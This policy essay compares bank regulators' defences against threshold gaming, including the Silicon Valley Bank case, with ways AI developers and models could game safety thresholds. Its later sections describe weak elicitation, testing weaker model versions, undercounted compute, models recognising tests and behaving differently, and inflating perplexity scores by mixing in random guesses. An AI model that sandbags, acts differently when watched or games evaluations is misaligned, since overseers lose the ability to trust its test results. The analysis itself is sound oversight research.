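Banks responded by keeping their assets just below the thresholds, especially the $10 billion one. Those that crossed often did so by buying another bank, which spread the cost of the new rules over more business. New York Community Bancorp ended both 2016 and 2017 with about $49 billion of assets. It passed $50 billion in 2018, the year Congress raised that threshold.

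This shows that the rules were expensive for banks near the threshold, but not that staying below it made anyone less safe. A bank that stops growing at $49 billion may even be easier to supervise. But it harms the borrowers it turns away, and it undermines supervision if it takes bigger risks without growing.

Smaller steps reduce the incentive to stay below any one of them. Under the Federal Reserve's March proposal, the surcharge for the largest banks would rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. By staying just below a step, a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would reduce its capital requirement by $1 billion instead of $5 billion. The bank would always be close to some step, but staying below it wouldn't justify distorting its business much.

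Dollar thresholds also become stricter over time without anyone deciding that they should. Inflation pushes banks over a fixed threshold even if their relative size and risk haven't changed, and some American thresholds have stayed the same for four decades, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The Federal Reserve is preparing a proposal to adjust its thresholds every five years. In the surcharge proposal, it would adjust the score for economic growth every year, except when average growth is negative, because the surcharge would otherwise rise in a recession.

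The same proposal would remove a flaw in the American score. Part of the score divides a bank's short-term borrowing by its risk-weighted assets, so a bank can lower its score by taking on more risk without reducing its short-term borrowing.

### Moving business outside the rules

Before 2007, many banks set up separate companies, called conduits, that bought mortgages and other loans with money borrowed for a few weeks at a time. The banks promised to provide cash if investors stopped lending. American rules required only about a tenth as much capital for such a promise as for the loans themselves. When investors did stop lending in August 2007, the banks had to provide the cash and took back risk that they held little capital against.

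Supervisors then raised the charge for these promises, and new accounting standards put many conduits back on the banks' balance sheets. These changes largely solved the problem with conduits, but other business continued to leave the banks. Over the past 15 years, much American mortgage lending and servicing has moved to nonbank companies. Bowman attributes this partly to capital rules that she considers too strict for low-risk activities.

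One example is the right to collect payments on a mortgage for a fee. Above a certain amount, a bank must deduct the value of these rights from its capital, so each extra 100 of rights reduces its capital by 100. The March proposals would instead give them a risk weight of 250%, so a bank with a 9% capital requirement would need only 22.5 of capital for each 100. That could bring some of the business back to supervised banks, but it would do so by weakening the rule.

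Rules can instead follow the business. Dodd-Frank let a council of American regulators place individual financial companies under the Federal Reserve if their failure could threaten the system. The council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. GE Capital sold most of its business, MetLife overturned its designation in court, and the council released the other two. By the end of 2018, no company was still designated. Firms find it hard to anticipate how regulators will use a power that depends on judgement, but regulators have to be willing to use it and able to defend their decisions.

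Moving lending out of banks isn't always bad. A lender without insured deposits can fail at its investors' expense, and the risk may have left the banks. But a bank is still exposed if it has promised to support the new lender or has lent it most of its money, as with the conduits.

### Scenarios that banks don't know in advance

A bank that knows the details of a stress test can choose assets that do well in it. The Federal Reserve used to announce each year's hypothetical recession after the date of the balance sheets it tested, and it kept much of its modelling confidential. Banks complained that they couldn't plan for requirements they couldn't predict, and some of their associations sued. The Federal Reserve previewed its plans for more openness in a joint motion to pause the lawsuit, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

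On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its stress test scenarios and models each year and to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Publishing the models helps outsiders find errors in them, but it also lets banks look for assets whose risks the models underestimate.

The timing of the snapshot can limit the damage. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve published draft scenarios in October 2025, two months before the snapshot, and the final ones were "substantially similar", so banks had time to adjust. The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed moving future snapshots from 31 December to 30 September. If it takes the snapshot before it publishes the draft, banks can comment on the scenario but can't prepare their balance sheets for it. They could still learn from the models, which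 change less from year to year.

The extra requirements for individual banks depend on supervisors' judgement instead of a published test. Finadium notes that Garcia and colleagues favour averages and more use of judgement for the surcharge. Judgement is harder to game than a formula because a bank can't calculate exactly what will satisfy supervisors. But it also gives supervisors more room to delay, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank.

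### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology start-ups and took their deposits. Its assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank.

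SVB did not need to stay below a threshold because the thresholds had been raised. Its chief executive asked Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion line, and Congress did so in 2018. A year later, the Federal Reserve gave banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets milder rules that took effect in stages. A bank entered this group when its average assets over four quarters passed $100 billion, as SVB's did in mid-2021. SVB would have taken its first federal stress test in 2024.

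This gradual approach suits a bank that grows slowly, but SVB grew so fast that it failed before some of the rules for its size applied. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review estimated that under the earlier rules SVB would have been 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and 17% short by February 2023. The assets required by those rules would not have covered withdrawals on the scale of March 2023, but the shortfall would have forced the bank and its supervisors to act sooner.

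SVB counted as well capitalised under prompt corrective action until it failed, and it reported a CET1 ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022. A bank of its size could leave losses on bonds available for sale out of its capital. Including those losses would have reduced the ratio to a little over 10%, still comfortably above the requirement. Most of SVB's losses, about $15 billion, were on bonds that it said it would hold until they matured. Accounting rules let any bank ignore such losses until it sells the bonds, and SVB's exceeded all of its CET1 capital.

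An earlier stress test might not have helped either. Rising interest rates hurt SVB, but in the Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, short-term rates stayed or fell close to zero. Keeping a scenario secret does little good unless it also covers the risks banks face.

SVB's supervisors saw many of its problems. They criticised its planning for withdrawals in 2021 and its management in 2022, but they gave it time to improve and were still preparing a formal enforcement action when it collapsed. By then it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had been too slow to recognise how serious the problems were and to insist that the bank fix them. The graduated thresholds delayed the stricter rules, and the supervisors who could have made up for the delay waited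 for more evidence.

### The American rules in December 2026

American regulators are now changing most of these defences at once. Some of the changes make gaming harder, but several lower the requirements.

| Rule | Change | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharge data | Daily or monthly averages for some year-end figures | Proposed | Makes window-dressing harder |
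| Surcharge steps | 0.1 points instead of 0.5 | Proposed | Makes each step less worth avoiding |
| Surcharge score | Most weights divided by 1.2, then linked to growth | Proposed | Lowers requirements |
| Leverage ratio for the largest banks | Smaller buffer | Final | Weakens the backstop |
| Stress tests | Comment on scenarios and models, two-year averages | Final | Steadier, but easier to prepare for |
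| Losses on bonds available for sale | Banks with $100 billion to $700 billion must count most of them | Proposed | Closes a gap that SVB used |

The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that banks would have five years to phase in the last change. Even when fully phased in, it would cover only the smaller part of SVB's losses.

National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports that the March proposals would together reduce required capital by billions of dollars. Bowman calls the effect on the largest banks modest and says requirements would stay above those in the 2019 rules. A requirement that banks can't easily game could reasonably be a little lower than one they can, since more of the capital would be real. But regulators should first show that the averages and smaller steps work. Most of the planned reduction comes from adjusting the surcharge for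 economic growth and correcting the weight it gives to short-term borrowing, not from the averages and smaller steps.

FindKnowDo's *Fed's Bowman Outlines Four Principles for Improving Bank Regulation and Supervision* describes a new statement of principles that emphasizes detecting material risks early. Examiners may record weaknesses that fall short of a violation as "supervisory observations". These changes could help examiners concentrate on a problem like SVB's bonds instead of dozens of lesser findings. They could also make examiners slower to insist on fixes, because a weakness often looks minor until interest rates rise or depositors leave.

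## How AI developers and models can game thresholds

An AI developer has more chances than a bank to game a threshold, because it usually writes the threshold, designs the test and reports the result. There is little evidence so far that any developer has deliberately gamed one. Several practices that would make gaming possible are well documented, but they also have innocent explanations, so the table separates practice from motive.

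| Practice | Has it happened? | Has a developer used it to avoid a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Documented | Only predicted |
| Testing a version other than the one deployed | Documented | Only predicted |
| Keeping a strong model for internal use | Documented | Only predicted |
| Training just below a compute threshold | Only predicted | Only predicted |
| Training towards a known test | Alleged | Only predicted |
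| Rewriting a threshold as it comes near | Documented | Alleged |

### The evidence for each practice

In its 2024 evaluation report on Claude 3, Anthropic said it expected that its tests had substantially under-elicited the model, meaning they had not drawn out its full capabilities. It later acknowledged that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. An employee explained that Claude 3 was so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have changed the result. Relying on a margin in this way is reasonable, but a weak test also takes less work than a thorough one and gives the lower score that a company would prefer, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the weakness was deliberate.

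Anthropic also tested a different version of Claude 3 from the one it released. It removed the model's refusals to measure dangerous abilities, and conceded that its method might have damaged those abilities. Its October 2024 policy left another gap, because Anthropic could rely on the assessment of a model's predecessor when it released the model between full assessments.

Developers routinely have stronger models than the ones they sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points to a gap in OpenAI's own figures between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The gap isn't suspicious in itself, because a company needs time to test a new model, but a threshold that applies only at launch doesn't cover the internal model. California's law partly addresses this problem. It requires a developer's framework to cover internal deployment too, as Stelling,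 Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

An AI developer could stop training just below a compute threshold, as American banks stopped growing just below $10 billion of assets. But it may not need to, because some of the compute it uses may not be counted. The research group Epoch AI points out that the usual count covers pretraining and post-training, while developers also improve models with synthetic data and with distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers. Suppose stricter rules begin at 100 units of compute, and a developer uses 70 on pretraining, 20 on post-training and 40 on generating training data with an older model. It has used 130 units, but the regulator counts 90. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws also assumed progress would come from larger pretraining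 runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer.

Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks but low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, so training towards a known test works differently in the two cases. To lower a dangerous-ability score, a developer could remove the test's exact tasks from the training data and leave closely related knowledge in place. The existing allegations concern ordinary benchmarks. METR, for example, thought that other companies' models might be more closely tuned to benchmarks than Anthropic's.

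### Telling honest revision from gaming

Developers sometimes have good reasons to rewrite a threshold, since tests go out of date and a threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing. Outsiders can judge a change by asking who proposed it, when, and whether it favours the firm. Nobody should object if outside experts suggest a stricter threshold a year before any model is near it. But if a company loosens a threshold by itself after seeing a model's score, outsiders should assume it is gaming the threshold until the company shows otherwise. Most real cases fall somewhere between these two.

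Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They warn that outsiders can't easily distinguish weakening from legitimate adaptation unless developers keep changelogs and state their reasons.

The dispute over Anthropic's early autonomy threshold shows how hard this can be even with the documents available. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards if a model showed early signs that it could replicate itself without human help. The threshold was a 50% success rate on tasks that would take an expert 2 to 8 hours each. An appendix listed five tasks but described them as placeholders that would almost certainly change. Anthropic's report on Claude 3 later described 50% on a suite of five tasks as a "yellow line", an early warning below the real threshold.

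A critic accused Anthropic of quietly turning the threshold into a warning. Anthropic said in October 2024 that it had changed the placeholder tasks and that the new ones made a stronger test. It also said its policy was ambiguous about whether this change required a formal update. An employee added that a yellow line was the score at which the company could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Another reader compared the documents and concluded that Anthropic hadn't clearly changed its policy, and the critic withdrew the accusation.

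Anthropic made this change alone and during the round of testing it applied to, which looks bad. But it isn't clear that the change moved the threshold in Anthropic's favour. The policy had said in advance that the tasks would change, and Anthropic's testers believed that Claude 3 was below even the yellow line. Anthropic seems to have been careless with its wording rather than to have gamed the threshold.

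The argument about wording distracted from whether the yellow line was far enough below the threshold. With only five tasks in the sample, a model that can do exactly half of all such tasks has a 50% chance of passing two or fewer, and then the warning fails. But Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 1 attempt in 15 would pass about half the tasks. The policy didn't make clear whether the threshold meant succeeding in half of all attempts, which would leave a wide margin, or being able to do half the tasks at all, which would leave none.

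Anthropic's October 2024 revision looks like a real loosening in the company's favour, though not an attempt to escape a particular test. Software tasks of 2 to 8 hours became a "checkpoint", by which the company aimed to have met, or be close to meeting, its stronger security standard. The new automated-research threshold was much higher. Anthropic proposed the change itself, but it published the change with an explanation and had no published result that the change would have excused.

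A later change is harder to judge. Anthropic's 2025 policy named sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible danger but said the threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Anterola and colleagues record that version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026 without resolving this, although the company continued to test for it. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview had completed an entire simulated attack on a corporate network. Anthropic again made the change alone, and this time a relevant model was close. The change also favoured the company, because a finished threshold might have required new safeguards. But it removed no safeguard that Anthropic was already required to have, so the timing justifies asking for an explanation but doesn't prove bad faith. Anthropic should also explain the timing of its July 2026 rewording of the automated-research threshold, which it met four months later,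 even though its stated reason for the rewording was sensible.

### Thresholds too vague to break

A developer doesn't need to game a threshold it never clearly states. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

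These grades assess companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and several companies have rewritten their frameworks since. The grades are still useful evidence about what outsiders can check. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear, so developers have a reason to keep their promises vague. Much of this vagueness seems avoidable, because a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

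### Models that recognise a test

A bank may understate the risk of a loan, but an AI model, unlike a loan, may itself behave differently when it recognises a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports signs of this in 43% of its automated audit transcripts.

The same post criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without an estimate, a developer can't correct its test results, so it needs a wider margin. Running the same test more often won't solve the problem, because even a long run of failures shows only what the model does under test conditions. Nor will comparing an ordinary evaluation with a more thorough one by outside experts, because the model may recognise both as tests.

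In the earlier example, the 7.5x margin included 2x for abilities that testers missed. If the developer doubled that allowance to 4x, the margin would rise to 15x, and the part it may never use would rise from 3x to 6x. Nobody can yet justify a particular figure, so the developer should also rely more on safeguards that don't depend on test results, such as securing the weights and limiting access. It should not narrow its margin just because a model behaved well in tests.

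### The perplexity proposal

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure, perplexity, that is supposed to be harder to dispute than a list of dangerous abilities. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the actual next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

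In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own scores on 22 November and argued for using the measure in shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's chief executive and president backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

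Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but named three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them: loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number through their choice of training setup or test format, and a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

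The figures support the first point.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against scores below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The index is Anthropic's own, so outsiders have to take these scores on trust too, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

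Perplexity is also easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to words that do occur. An auditor would notice that, but mixing 4% random guesses into the model's predictions during the test would be subtler. This would raise a loss of 0.76 to about 0.80 without changing the underlying model.

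Scores can differ between companies even when nobody is gaming them. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and each company splits text differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that each company measures loss on its own private code, so the levels aren't comparable between companies.

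Even if companies kept to a limit honestly, it would only slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If that also held for the leading companies and for effective compute, a 6x margin that lasts about 10 months at 9x annual growth would last about 19 months. That would be a large gain, but the estimate may not carry over, since companies would put more effort into other methods once pretraining was limited. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) observes that they could also keep improving their pretraining methods without using them. Progress could then catch up quickly if the limit were lifted or one company broke it.

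Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections but still think a perplexity limit would help, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect blatant cheating to be caught and the standard to improve with use. That seems right if perplexity is one limit among several, but as the only limit it would reward the developer that moved fastest into reinforcement learning, which produces gains that perplexity does not capture.

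### Which bank remedies carry over

The lesson from bank regulation that carries over best is to use several different kinds of measure. A bank that lowers its risk estimates still faces the leverage ratio, and a developer that held down its loss would still face a capability test. Kaplan doesn't want to abandon loss as a measure, and according to oaoage Anthropic plans to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Inputs could be measured too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose what they use their computing power for and that an independent auditor verify it. A company can train a model to do badly on a test, but it would find it harder to hide that most of its chips were being used to develop a stronger model. The strictest measure should decide, because a developer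 that could choose its measure would choose the most flattering one.

Tests held by outsiders matter more in AI than in banking, since a bank can't rewrite its supervisor's examination. In September 2026 leading developers committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this but warns that it may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it does such evaluations itself, but its conditions are sensible. The evaluators would also need to keep some questions secret and replace them often, because a developer whose computers run the test can record the questions.

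Surprise checks work less well on AI developers than on banks. Banks shrink their balance sheets for a known reporting date, and averages or surprise checks stop them. A developer can't make a model less capable for a day, but it can give the testers a weaker version. A supervisor could prevent this by running unannounced tests through an ordinary customer account and comparing the results with the official ones. For internal models, it would need inspectors who could pick any version from the company's records. None of these measures would stop a model from recognising that it was being tested.

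Giving every developer the same test would make their claims comparable. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines them by the extra harm it would cause. One model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. They propose a common minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it, and any company could still set a stricter one. For perplexity, Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset, and measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem of models dividing text into different tokens. But a shared test gives every developer the same target to train towards. It can also have a blind spot that makes every model look safer than it is, just as a comparison between banks fails if they all understate risk.

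The last remedy is a crude backstop like the banks' output floor, and training compute is the obvious measure to base it on. A model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, including compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, should count as having reached the alert level until outside testers show otherwise. Models below that amount should still face the other tests, because they may be dangerous if compute is a poor guide to capability.
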